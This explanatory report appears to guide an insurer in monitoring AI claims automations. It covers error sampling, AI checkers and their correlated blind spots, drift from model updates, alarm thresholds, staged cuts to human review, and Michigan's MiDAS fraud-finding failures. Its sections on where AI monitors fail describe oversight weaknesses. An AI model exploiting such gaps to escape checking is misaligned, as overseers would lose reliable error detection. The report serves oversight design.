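Checking 100 cases a month gives a reasonably good estimate of a high-tier automation's error rate over a quarter or a year, but one month's figure is imprecise. A single month's sample also has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰). If an automation handles only 80 cases a month, the handlers can check every case instead of sampling.

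The few checks made in the low tier can reliably reveal only serious faults. If a mailbox sorter starts getting 30% of its emails wrong, checking one email a month for a year has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error, though the first will take a little over three months to find on average. If it gets 5% wrong, the chance is only 46%. When a check finds an error, the handlers should immediately look at another 30 or so cases from the same automation.

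Pooling the low tier's 2,880 checks a year gives a much more precise error rate, but only for the tier as a whole. If one automation got every case wrong and the other 239 made no errors, the pooled error rate would be about 0.4%. The pooled rate also gives an automation that handles 50 emails a month the same weight as one that handles 50,000, unless the insurer weights the results by volume.

Medicare faced the same limit with a much larger sample. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reviews a random sample of claims from the traditional public programme each year, according to its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. For fiscal 2025, CMS estimated that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper. Until 2003, the US health department's inspector general produced this estimate from about 6,000 claims, which was enough for a national rate but not for separate rates by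 contractor or type of provider. CMS now samples about 37,500 claims.

### Using a second AI model as a checker

A second AI model can check every payment for a small fraction of what it would cost to have handlers do it. FurtherAI, which sells such software, promotes AI as a way to audit every claim instead of a sample. But like the override rate, the flag rate (the share of claims that the checker marks as wrong) depends on how many errors the checker misses and how many correct decisions it flags, as well as on the true error rate.

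Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. It will flag about 3.6% of payments, and more than half of its flags will be false alarms.

The insurer can correct the flag rate with human labels, meaning the handlers' own answers on a random subsample:

1. The checker reads every case and flags 4% as wrong.
2. Handlers judge a random subsample, without seeing the flags, and find that 2.5% are wrong.
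3. The insurer looks up the checker's flag rate in the same subsample, which is 3.5%.
4. The checker overstated the error rate there by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all cases is 4% − 1% = 3%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and showed that it gives valid ranges without assumptions about how the AI model works. The method still needs a random subsample and accurate human answers.

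A valid range isn't necessarily a narrow one. *PPI++* (2023) notes that when the AI's predictions are poor, the original correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. Its solution is to multiply the adjustment by a factor, λ, chosen to make the range as narrow as possible:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (flag rate in all cases − flag rate in the subsample)

With λ = 1, this gives 2.5% + (4% − 3.5%), the same 3% as before. With λ = 0, the insurer ignores the checker.

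Suppose the handlers judge 1,000 of the 32,000 payments and find 25 errors. The checker flagged 35 of those 1,000 payments, including 20 of the 25 errors. The best λ is then about 0.55, and the three methods give these results.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers only | 2.5% | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 3.9% |
| Correction with λ = 0.55 | 2.8% | 2.0% to 3.5% |

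The last result is about as precise as an estimate from 1,750 cases judged by handlers, so this checker saves roughly 190 hours of their time. If the checker had flagged only five of the 25 errors, the correction with λ = 1 would have given a range of 1.6% to 4.4%, and the insurer would have done better to ignore the checker.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding in advance how many human labels to collect. According to the paper, planners who treat the AI's answers as human labels will collect too few human labels.

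A different correction rearranges the flag-rate formula, as the insurer did with the override rate:

*e* = (flag rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this version and adds confidence intervals. An insurer could measure *s* and *f* once and reuse them for every automation, but only if the checker is equally good at judging all of them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a checker's accuracy may change with the model it is judging. Fiedler measured checkers by *s* − *f*, which is 0 for a checker that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same checker scored 0.18 when judging one model's answers and 0.53 when judging another's. Using one calibration for both could make the worse model look better, with an uncertainty range that excluded the true value. The insurer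 therefore needs new human labels for each automation it checks this way, and whenever it changes the automation's model or the checker's.

### How reliable AI checkers are

AI checkers can be very good at finding errors. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), AI models checked whether sources supported the claims in AI-generated search answers. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims, of which Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. The models also wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims. Agreement was lower, at 80% to 90%, with a second annotator who judged a different sample.

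False alarms looked unimportant because almost half the claims in the first annotator's sample were unsupported. But if a checker with the lowest false-alarm rate (3 in 55) read 10,000 payments, of which only 200 were wrong, it would flag about 535 correct payments. Even if it also found all 200 wrong ones, almost three-quarters of its flags would be false.

Checkers can also be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI checker and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, but the checker marked 37.9% of the answers wrong and the people marked 28% wrong. Most disagreements were over answers that the people accepted and the checker rejected, such as correct answers that lacked detail. An insurer using a checker this strict would overstate its error rate by about ten percentage points.

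A checker's accuracy also depends on the material it is given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of a checker that flagged a faulty answer only when it was also given the three source passages. A checker that receives the automation's summary without the customer's email is limited in the same way as a human reviewer who sees only the summary.

Giving an AI checker the policy wording may not be enough if the wording is unusual. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI checkers often disregard a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. The experiment used deliberately swapped answers to general questions, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with insurance policies. But a checker could plausibly apply the industry's usual definition of a gradual leak when the insurer's own policy defines it differently.

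The most serious weakness is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the automation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

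Newer models haven't solved this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each was 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If the average correlation is *ρ*, then *n* checkers provide about as much information as

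*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For these three, the result is 1.4. Ten smaller checkers, built from five openly available models, were worth about 3.5.

A more expensive checker may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the errors a fast AI classifier made most confidently. Language models judging the same cases repeated 96% of those errors, compared with about 50% expected if the models' errors were unrelated to the classifier's. The same suppliers' higher-priced models repeated them too. The cases were student essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, and some of the apparent errors may reflect flawed human ratings. Still, an insurer may not get an independent opinion by using a checker from another supplier.

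Suppose the household claims automation and its checker both misread a clause and approve repairs that the policy excludes. The checker's flag rate won't change, however many payments it reads. A handler who judges some of those payments from the documents can still find the error, so the insurer can't replace the human subsample with a second or third model.

InsClaimBench is the most relevant test for an insurer, and its results are a reason for caution. The six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly decided whether to pay or refuse a claim in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with 97% for the experts. A model that checked payments by deciding each claim afresh, and was wrong this often, would flag far more correct payments than wrong ones. However, the claims were synthetic, and many were variants designed to test whether a model noticed one changed fact, so the models might do better on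 routine claims.

For now, AI checkers are probably more useful for finding suspicious cases than for measuring the error rate. Handlers can examine the payments the checkers flag and correct some errors that a small random sample would miss.

### Comparison with closed-file audits

Claims departments already run closed-file audits, in which experienced staff re-examine settled claims. The main purpose is to reduce claims leakage, the money an insurer loses through mistakes and inefficiency in claims handling. An auditor quoted by Claims Journal (2012) recommends starting with types of insurance that have many small claims, because small overpayments add up across a company. PropertyCasualty360's *Effective Claim Audits* (2009) adds that overpayments are hard to recover.

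These audits can be quite formal. CAR (2026), which runs a shared pool for vehicle insurance in Massachusetts, audits participating insurers' commercial claims every two years. It selects 220 claims at random, 55 for each of four types of cover. It classes a failure as major if it affects how the insurer handles claims and may cause overpayments, and as minor if it does neither. Insurers can challenge a finding by supplying documents, and CAR reviews large losses separately each quarter.

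Much of this would work for AI automations, especially the separate treatment of serious errors and the right to challenge a finding. The sample would need weighting to give an overall error rate, because each type of cover contributes 55 claims regardless of how common it is. Fifty-five claims is also a small sample for judging one type of cover, since even finding no errors would only indicate an error rate below about 5.5%.

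The audits often have a narrower purpose, though. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy that advises insurers on closed-claim reviews, describes the aim as finding money that the insurer should not have paid. It estimates these losses at 5% to 15% of claims costs, but it has an interest in a high figure. An audit that looks for overpayments would overlook customers who received too little or nothing. Medicare's reviewers check for both kinds of error by testing whether claims were "paid or denied properly" (CMS, 2026).

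A traditional auditor also usually sees the original decision and the handler's notes explaining it. The notes help the auditor understand what happened, but they make it easier to agree with the handler. With an automation, the insurer can have someone decide the case without seeing the original decision, then open the stored inputs and instructions to find the cause of any error.

An automation can repeat the same mistake in every similar claim until somebody corrects it, so the insurer should check it every month and, after finding even one serious error, look for others like it. An audit every year or two may be enough for human handlers, whose mistakes vary from person to person.

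## Detecting drift into wrong decisions

Drift is a change over time in an automation's inputs, model, rules or surroundings that makes its decisions worse. An automation that passed every test in September can be making many more mistakes by March, even if nobody at the insurer has changed it. Re-deciding a sample of cases each month measures the error rate directly but can take months to show a rise, so the insurer also needs faster signals, even though they are less reliable.

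### Where drift comes from

The claims themselves can change. After a storm, the invented insurer's household automation receives hundreds of photographs of damaged roofs, but it was tested mostly on burst pipes. Document layouts can change too. If a large repair firm redesigns its invoice and prints the deposit where the total used to be, the automation may start paying customers only the deposit.

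Sometimes the claims look the same as before, but the right decision has changed. If roofing prices rise by 20% in a year, a model trained on last year's invoices will treat honest bills as inflated. If a new policy wording covers gradual leaks up to $2,000, an automation that correctly refused those claims under the old wording should now pay them. If *X* is the facts of a claim and *Y* the right decision, a storm changes P(*X*), the mix of claims, while a new wording changes P(*Y* | *X*), the right decision for a given claim. Monitoring the mix of claims can't reveal a change in the right decision.

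Instructions and reference documents change too. The claims department might move its list of standard repair prices to a new folder while the automation keeps reading the old one. Rencore's *Copilot Studio agent sprawl reaches critical mass* describes this as a common problem with low-code agents, which then give out-of-date answers or fail silently. Rencore sells software for finding such agents, so it benefits if the problem looks common.

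Customers and suppliers also adapt to the system. If a repairer learns that a person reviews payments above $2,250, he may split a $3,000 job into two invoices.

Finally, the AI model's supplier may update or retire it. Drift from such changes is the best measured, because researchers can give two versions the same task.

### How much a new model version can change

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of how relevant passages were to search queries with grades from successive versions of several models, all given the same instructions. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries.

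Across both sets of queries, about 28% of all grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the grades that were previously right, but its accuracy figures add up only if it is a share of all grades.

Under a second set of instructions, which broke the task into smaller questions, the same upgrade raised exact matches from 39% to 45%. An insurer can't tell from a model's general reputation whether an upgrade will help, so it has to test the upgrade with its own instructions. Some updates change very little. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of grades from right to wrong under the first set of instructions.

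A better average can also hide new mistakes. An upgrade of Meta's Llama model raised exact matches from 23% to 36% on one of two sets of queries, but about 7% of its grades across both sets went from right to wrong. At an insurer, similar errors could mean refusing valid claims that would have been paid before the upgrade.

Newer models can also be stricter. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average mark, and the largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered it by 133 points. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and marking essays differs from judging claims.

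Still, many firms went through that same change of model in 2026 without choosing to. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reposts a Microsoft notice, reports that from May 30 Microsoft automatically moved agents on its low-code platform Copilot Studio from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Administrators could delay the move once, by 30 days. Microsoft warned that tone, formatting or response quality might differ.

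A low-code automation's model can also change in ways that are harder to notice. Microsoft says it periodically upgrades the default model in its prompt builder, and that agents fall back on this model when their chosen one is unavailable. The platform could therefore switch an automation to a model that nobody at the firm has tested for its task.

### Changes without a new version

Pinning a dated model version may not prevent all unexpected changes in its behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June. The measured effect appeared in the May runs but was zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, though this is an inference from one case.

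Model names without a date offer even less protection against drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although the model's name stayed the same.

A model's answers can get worse without any change to the model if the computers that run it develop a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes weeks of intermittently worse answers from the company's Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that one of these bugs misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

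A single added instruction can make an automation's output worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told its programming assistant, Claude Code, to be less wordy. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the line four days later. Two unrelated changes had already affected other users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026), a publication for software developers, reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. In the invented insurer's set of 500 test cases, a 3% drop would be 15 cases.

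### When the supplier retires a model

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, according to *Model deprecations*. Requests to the model fail after that date. The notice period was exactly 60 days, the minimum Anthropic gives for its public models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models. On June 11, 2026, for example, it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on December 11.

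Sixty days is short for a firm with many automations. If 30 of the insurer's automations use the same model, the insurer has two days to test each one, including weekends. It should start with the high-tier automations and leave time to rewrite instructions that no longer work. The deadline may also depend on where the insurer buys access, because some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates. The register should record the platform as well as the model.

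When a vendor automatically replaces a retired model, the automation keeps running, and the insurer may not notice that the decisions have changed. If requests failed instead, the insurer would at least know that something was wrong. On Copilot Studio, Microsoft lets customers go back to the retired model for 30 days after an automatic upgrade, which gives the insurer time to compare the two models on real claims.

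### Signals, from fastest to most reliable

The delays in this table are rough estimates for the invented insurer.

| Signal | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input mix, such as causes of loss or invoice layouts | Hours | Changes in the right answer |
| Output mix, such as refusals for each reason | Hours | Errors that cancel out |
| Overrides | Days | Errors that reviewers overlook or never see |
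| Complaints and appeals | Weeks or months | Overpayments, and customers who don't complain |
| Sampled errors | One to three months | Rare errors |
| Final losses | Months for claims, years for underwriting | Underpayments and wrongful refusals |

In the case of the redesigned invoice, suppose the repair firm issues 4% of the invoices that the automation pays. On the first day, the input mix shows an unfamiliar layout, which may or may not matter. Within a week, the output mix shows a sharp drop in average payments to this firm's customers. There are no overrides, because nobody reviews these payments. A few customers complain after two weeks. The next monthly sample of 100 payments contains about six errors instead of two, and a handler who opens the files can see why.

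The insurer's total claims costs fall here because it is underpaying people, and a manager could easily mistake this for good news.

Rerunning the fixed test cases every week, even when nobody has changed anything, helps to separate a changed automation from a changed world. The claims in the test set never change, so if the answers do, the likely cause is the model, the instructions or a reference document. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure for comparing one version of a system with the next:

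*D* = share of test cases whose outcome differs between the two versions

The measure doesn't show whether the new outcomes are better. It also misses changes within an outcome. If the automation used to pay $900 on a claim and now pays $600, it still pays the claim, so *D* stays the same. The insurer should compare amounts as well.

Some answers will differ between runs even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites tests from 2023 in which unchanged versions of two models gave different answers when repeating a case 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. In a set of 500 cases, that would be 14 to 35 changed answers. If the insurer looked only at the count, it could miss the 15 or so changes caused by the faulty instruction about gradual leaks. But random changes go in both directions, while the faulty instruction only turns payments into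 refusals.

A small test set can be enough to detect large shifts. Sunkavalli estimated that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually reveal four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

Rerunning old cases can't reveal a storm, a new kind of fraud or a rise in repair costs. It is also falsely reassuring after the policy wording changes, unless somebody has updated the correct answers for those cases.

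### The population stability index

Banks often have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, so they watch whether new applicants still resemble earlier ones. The population stability index (PSI) puts this comparison into one number. The insurer divides its cases into categories. If *p* is a category's share in the baseline period and *q* its share now, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

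where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if nothing has moved. A common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The table shows the invented insurer's claims after a storm.

| Cause of claim | Baseline share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of water | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Storm | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Theft | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
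| Accidental damage | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.272 |

The result counts as a large change, but the automation may be deciding every storm claim correctly. The index measures how different the claims are, and different claims aren't necessarily harder to decide.

A faulty rule can have the opposite effect. The instruction about gradual leaks doesn't alter which claims arrive, so the index for causes of loss stays at 0. Even an index of the automation's decisions hardly moves. When refusals rise from 20% to 23%, it is

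0.03 × ln(0.23 ÷ 0.20) − 0.03 × ln(0.77 ÷ 0.80) = 0.005

or one-twentieth of the level that would worry anyone. Splitting refusals by reason works better here too.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a similar example from debt collection. A model that predicts who will repay can look stable while inflation makes it harder for the same kinds of people to pay. According to the review, stability measures are still useful as an early sign that something has changed.

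Small numbers also cause false alarms. A category that grows from 0.1% to 3% of claims adds about 0.1 to the index by itself. An automation with few cases will also produce high values by chance. When nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the index averages roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of current cases. With ten categories and 80 cases a month, the average is 9 ÷ 80 = 0.11, already above the usual warning level.

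*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes treating the index as a statistical test, so a bank can choose its false-alarm rate instead of using a fixed threshold. This would help an insurer whose automations handle very different numbers of cases.

### Too many alarms

Suppose the insurer tests five signals on each of its 300 automations every week, and sets each test to give a false alarm 1% of the time. It should expect 15 false alarms a week (300 × 5 × 0.01), or 780 a year. If the automations develop three real faults a month, as in the earlier example, and each fault sets off one alarm, fewer than one alarm in 20 will be real. Staff will probably stop investigating carefully, as reviewers do when errors are rare.

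The insurer could raise every threshold, but it would then miss more faults. Chishti and colleagues identify this trade-off as an open problem in testing model updates, because strict thresholds can cause too many false alarms and lenient ones can hide serious faults.

The monthly sample of household payments shows the same trade-off. Suppose the insurer raises an alarm when it finds five or more errors in 100 checks. If the true error rate is still 2%, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the point at which reviewing every payment would start to pay for itself, it will raise an alarm in only about 56% of months. The chance of no alarm for two months in a row is then 19%.

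### Running totals

The monthly rule discards useful information, because it treats four errors in a month the same as none. A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM (cumulative sum), carries that information forward. Each month, the insurer does this:

1. Take last month's total, starting from 0.
2. Add the number of errors found in this month's 100 checks.
3. Subtract 3, a number between the two errors expected at a 2% error rate and the five expected at 5%.
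4. If the result is negative, set it to 0.
5. Raise an alarm if the total is 4 or more.

If there are five, four and five errors in three successive months, the total goes from 2 to 3 to 5, and the alarm sounds in the third month. The table compares this with two rules that are applied to each month separately.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at a 2% error rate | Average time to detect a rise to 5% |
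|---|---|---|
| Five or more errors in a month | 20 months | 1.8 months |
| Six or more errors in a month | 65 months | 2.6 months |
| Running total of 4 or more | 91 months | 2.6 months |

The running total detects the rise as quickly as the six-error rule and gives about 30% fewer false alarms. If all 15 high-tier automations had a 2% error rate, they would produce about two false alarms a year under the running total and nine under the five-error rule.

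The running total raises fewer false alarms than the five-error rule, but it takes 0.8 months longer to detect a rise in wrong payments from 2% to 5%. That rise means 80 more wrong payments a month, which cost $32,000, so the delay adds about $26,000 to the cost of each such fault. If a handler needs only a few hours to investigate a false alarm, the insurer may prefer the five-error rule for this automation. The running total is better for automations where an investigation is expensive or a short delay does little harm.

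### Thresholds by tier and alarms for groups

The insurer can also accept more false alarms where mistakes matter most. In this table, the high tier keeps the 1% false-alarm rate, while the medium and low tiers have much lower rates. The insurer also tests the same five signals for ten groups of 30 automations that share a model.

| Tests | Tests a week | False-alarm rate | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
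| High tier | 75 | 1% | 0.75 |
| Medium tier | 225 | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Low tier | 1,200 | 0.05% | 0.6 |
| Groups sharing a model | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,550 | | 2.3 |

This reduces false alarms from 15 a week to about two. The insurer will take longer to notice a small fault in a mailbox sorter, but that delay is usually acceptable.

Testing a group of automations together can detect changes too small to see in any single one. Suppose a model update shifts a signal in all 30 automations by one standard deviation of its usual weekly variation. Testing each automation separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would detect the shift in only about 9% of them in a given week. Averaging the signal over the group reduces the random variation by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, if the automations vary independently. The group test would detect the shift more than 99% of the time.

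The insurer needs to test each automation individually as well as testing the group average, because the average is poor at detecting a fault in just one automation. If the signal shifts by three standard deviations in one automation and stays the same in the other 29, that automation's own test has a 75% chance of detecting the shift, and the group test has about a 4% chance.

Grouping alarms also helps the insurer find their cause. A storm will affect every automation that reads household claims, whichever model it uses. A model update may affect claims, underwriting and the IT help desk in the same week. If the register records each automation's model and data sources, the insurer can sort the week's alarms by both and see what they have in common. This won't always work, because several causes can produce one confusing pattern, as Anthropic's three overlapping changes did.

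### Who acts on an alarm, and by when

An alarm sent to a shared mailbox may wait there for weeks, so each alarm needs a named person and a deadline. The invented insurer uses these.

| Alarm | Who investigates | Start within | Decide within |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tier automation | Owner | 2 working hours | 1 working day |
| Medium-tier automation | Owner | 1 working day | 5 working days |
| Low-tier automation | Owner | 5 working days | 20 working days |
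| Group sharing a model or data source | Head of the central AI team | 2 working hours | 1 working day |

The owner's deputy takes over if the owner is away. If nobody starts in time, the platform alerts the owner's manager.

The investigator first reruns the fixed test cases. If the answers have changed, the investigator looks for a new model version, an edited instruction or a moved document. Otherwise, the investigator reads about 30 recent cases of the kind that set off the alarm and checks for a storm, a new form or new policy wording. For the household automation, both steps together should take no more than a day.

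The investigator then records one of three conclusions: the change is harmless, the automation needs extra checks until a fixed date, or the automation has a fault and must stop making the affected decisions. As with risk tiers, if the automation is in the high tier, someone outside the owner's department should confirm a "harmless" conclusion before anyone closes the alarm.

The high tier has a one-day limit because of the harm a fault can do in the meantime. The faulty instruction about gradual leaks, for example, causes the automation to wrongly refuse about five more customers every working day.

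## Reducing human review in stages

An insurer that samples finished decisions and watches for drift no longer needs a person to look at every case. At the hypothetical insurer, payments are the obvious place to cut back, because reviewing all 32,000 costs more than the errors it prevents. However, that comparison leaves out the other useful work reviewers do besides correcting errors, which a manager may not notice until the reviewers have left.

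### What review provides besides corrected errors

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes error correction from other roles a person can play, such as justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and making the system more resilient. An insurer that reduces human review of its payments faces more practical losses.

Each correction is an example of what the automation gets wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong payments correct 384 a year, while a random sample of 100 payments a month contains about 24 errors a year. The sample gives a better estimate of the error rate but contains fewer kinds of mistake. A fault that affects one payment in 1,000 causes 32 errors a year. Reviewers would catch about 19 of them, but a year's sample of 1,200 payments has a 30% chance of containing none (0.999¹²⁰⁰).

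Reviewers can also look into unusual cases. If a burst pipe affects two neighbours and the repair is billed on one invoice, an automation may pay the bill twice or pay only half of it. A handler who finds the invoice odd can phone one of the neighbours and ask about it.

Fraudsters may be more careful when somebody might read their claims. With 100 random checks among roughly 2,670 payments a month, handlers have a 3.75% chance of seeing any particular claim, so a single forgery will probably go unseen. If a group sends 20 forged claims a week, handlers have a 96% chance of seeing at least one within a month, but they still have to recognise it as forged, and the insurer will already have paid it.

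Finally, the insurer loses people who could take the work back. If one handler decides 1,000 claims a year, dealing with the payments from start to finish would take 32 handlers. Reviewing every payment, at 15 minutes each, takes only about six people, and reviewing the monthly sample takes a quarter of one person's time. The insurer therefore loses most of the capacity when it turns handlers into reviewers, before it cuts any review.

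### Four stages

The invented insurer could reduce review of its household payments as follows. "Clearly below 5%" means the whole 95% range for the error rate lies below the break-even rate for payments.

| Stage | Start when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow run, for at least two months. Handlers decide every claim, and the software only records what the automation would have done. | The automation passes its fixed test cases. | The automation repeats a serious mistake, such as misapplying a policy clause. |
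| 2. Review of every payment, for at least three months. | A random sample of shadow decisions puts the error rate clearly below 5%. | Overrides for one reason jump, or planted errors show that reviewers have stopped looking. |
| 3. Review of a random half for three months, then a random fifth for three months. | The error rate is still clearly below 5%, and the insurer has measured the catch rate. | Errors or suspected fraud rise among the unreviewed payments. |
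| 4. Straight-through processing, with a permanent random sample of 100 payments a month. | Stage 3 has ended without an unresolved alarm, and named staff could resume reviews within a week. | The monthly sample or another signal raises an alarm that the owner can't quickly explain. |

A shadow run is safe because no customer receives its decisions, but it can easily make the automation look more accurate than it is. If the handlers follow the same faulty written rule as the software, the two will agree almost perfectly. Senior staff should therefore judge a random sample of the shadow decisions against the policy wording, including cases where the handler and the automation agreed. A shadow run also can't show how fraudsters will respond to the automation, or whether reviewers will remain attentive once the automation does most of the work.

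In the third stage, software must choose at random which payments to review. If reviewers chose, they would probably skip the easy ones, and the unreviewed payments would look better than they should. Random selection also keeps repairers from learning which claims are paid without review.

This stage is also a small experiment on how much review helps. In the three months when people review half of the payments, each half contains 4,000 payments and about 80 errors. Reviewers should reduce the errors in their half to 32. Checking 300 finished payments from each half would turn up about two errors in the reviewed half and six in the unreviewed half. Those counts are too small to measure the benefit precisely, but they are enough to reveal a serious problem.

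At every stage, a person should review payments that are large, unusual or doubtful enough to justify the cost. When the model or policy wording changes, the automation should return to the first or second stage, perhaps for a shorter time. Someone outside the claims department should approve each move to the next stage, because the department benefits from the savings. The automation's owner should be able to move it back a stage without asking anyone.

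### What the insurer saves

The table compares reviewing every payment with reaching the last stage.

| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing 32,000 payments at $12 each | $384,000 |
| Less the permanent sample (1,200 payments at $12) | −$14,400 |
| Less the 384 errors that reviewers would have caught, at $400 each | −$153,600 |
| Net saving | $216,000 |

Reducing review in stages costs the insurer about $98,000 more than dropping it immediately after the shadow run, which is less than six months of the later saving. Over the nine months of full and partial review, the insurer spends $163,200 on reviewers, who prevent $65,280 of errors.

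The $216,000 annual saving assumes that the error rate stays at 2%, and it would disappear if the rate rose to 4.8%. It also leaves out fraud that starts because nobody is reviewing the claims. The group in the earlier example collects $18,000 a week from 20 forged claims. If reviewers would have stopped 60% of that, 20 weeks of such fraud would cancel the year's saving.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of keeping people able to take the work back. If the insurer kept two extra handlers in full practice at $80,000 each, the saving would fall to $56,000. It could spend less by training the people who review refusals to handle payments too, but there are only about three of them. The calculation doesn't include the value of the corrected cases or of a customer's chance to explain an odd invoice either.

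The insurer should still review every refusal, because errors there cost it far more.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency is a well-documented example of what can happen when software takes over decisions from staff. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect benefit fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. MiDAS followed fixed decision trees, so it wasn't an AI automation, but the agency faced the same choice about which steps should still involve a person.

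Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation or omission. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described how MiDAS dealt with that question:

1. The system compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who was out of work in January and earned money in March could therefore appear to have worked while claiming.
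2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, either through an online account or to the last address on file.
3. If she didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it found that she had committed fraud. It did the same if she ticked certain explanations, such as "I needed the money", even if she denied giving false information intentionally.
4. It demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she didn't pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

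Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the findings that people hadn't appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

| | Decided by computer | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
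| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

A higher figure of 93%, reported by the Associated Press (2017), covers only the first 20,000 or so cases handled solely by computer.

The two groups of cases were different to begin with, so we can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate. The second group involved contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), so it may have contained fewer people who had never seen the questionnaire. The court noted that the re-examination overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. If most of those cases were in the computer-only group, that group's reversal rate would be higher even if the investigators had added nothing.

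It is also unclear how many cases a computer decided alone. According to the agency's totals, 64% of the re-examined cases were in the computer group, but the court reported an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings might have resulted from automatic decisions. The two figures probably use different definitions. Staff could carry out most of the steps, and the court found that the amount of human input varied between cases.

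Even when people were involved, they might only have applied the same decision trees. The agency sent a questionnaire for one plaintiff, Michelle Davison, to an address where she probably no longer lived, and she never replied. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the steps in her file. An examiner swore that he had decided her case himself and that his manager had approved the decision. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

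According to the agency, most of the reversals involved claimants who had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The agency explained 6,872 reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), when it was halfway through its work on the cases with staff involvement. It attributed 72% of them to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Another 15% followed new information from claimants the agency managed to contact, who got the kind of hearing that the questionnaire had failed to give them.

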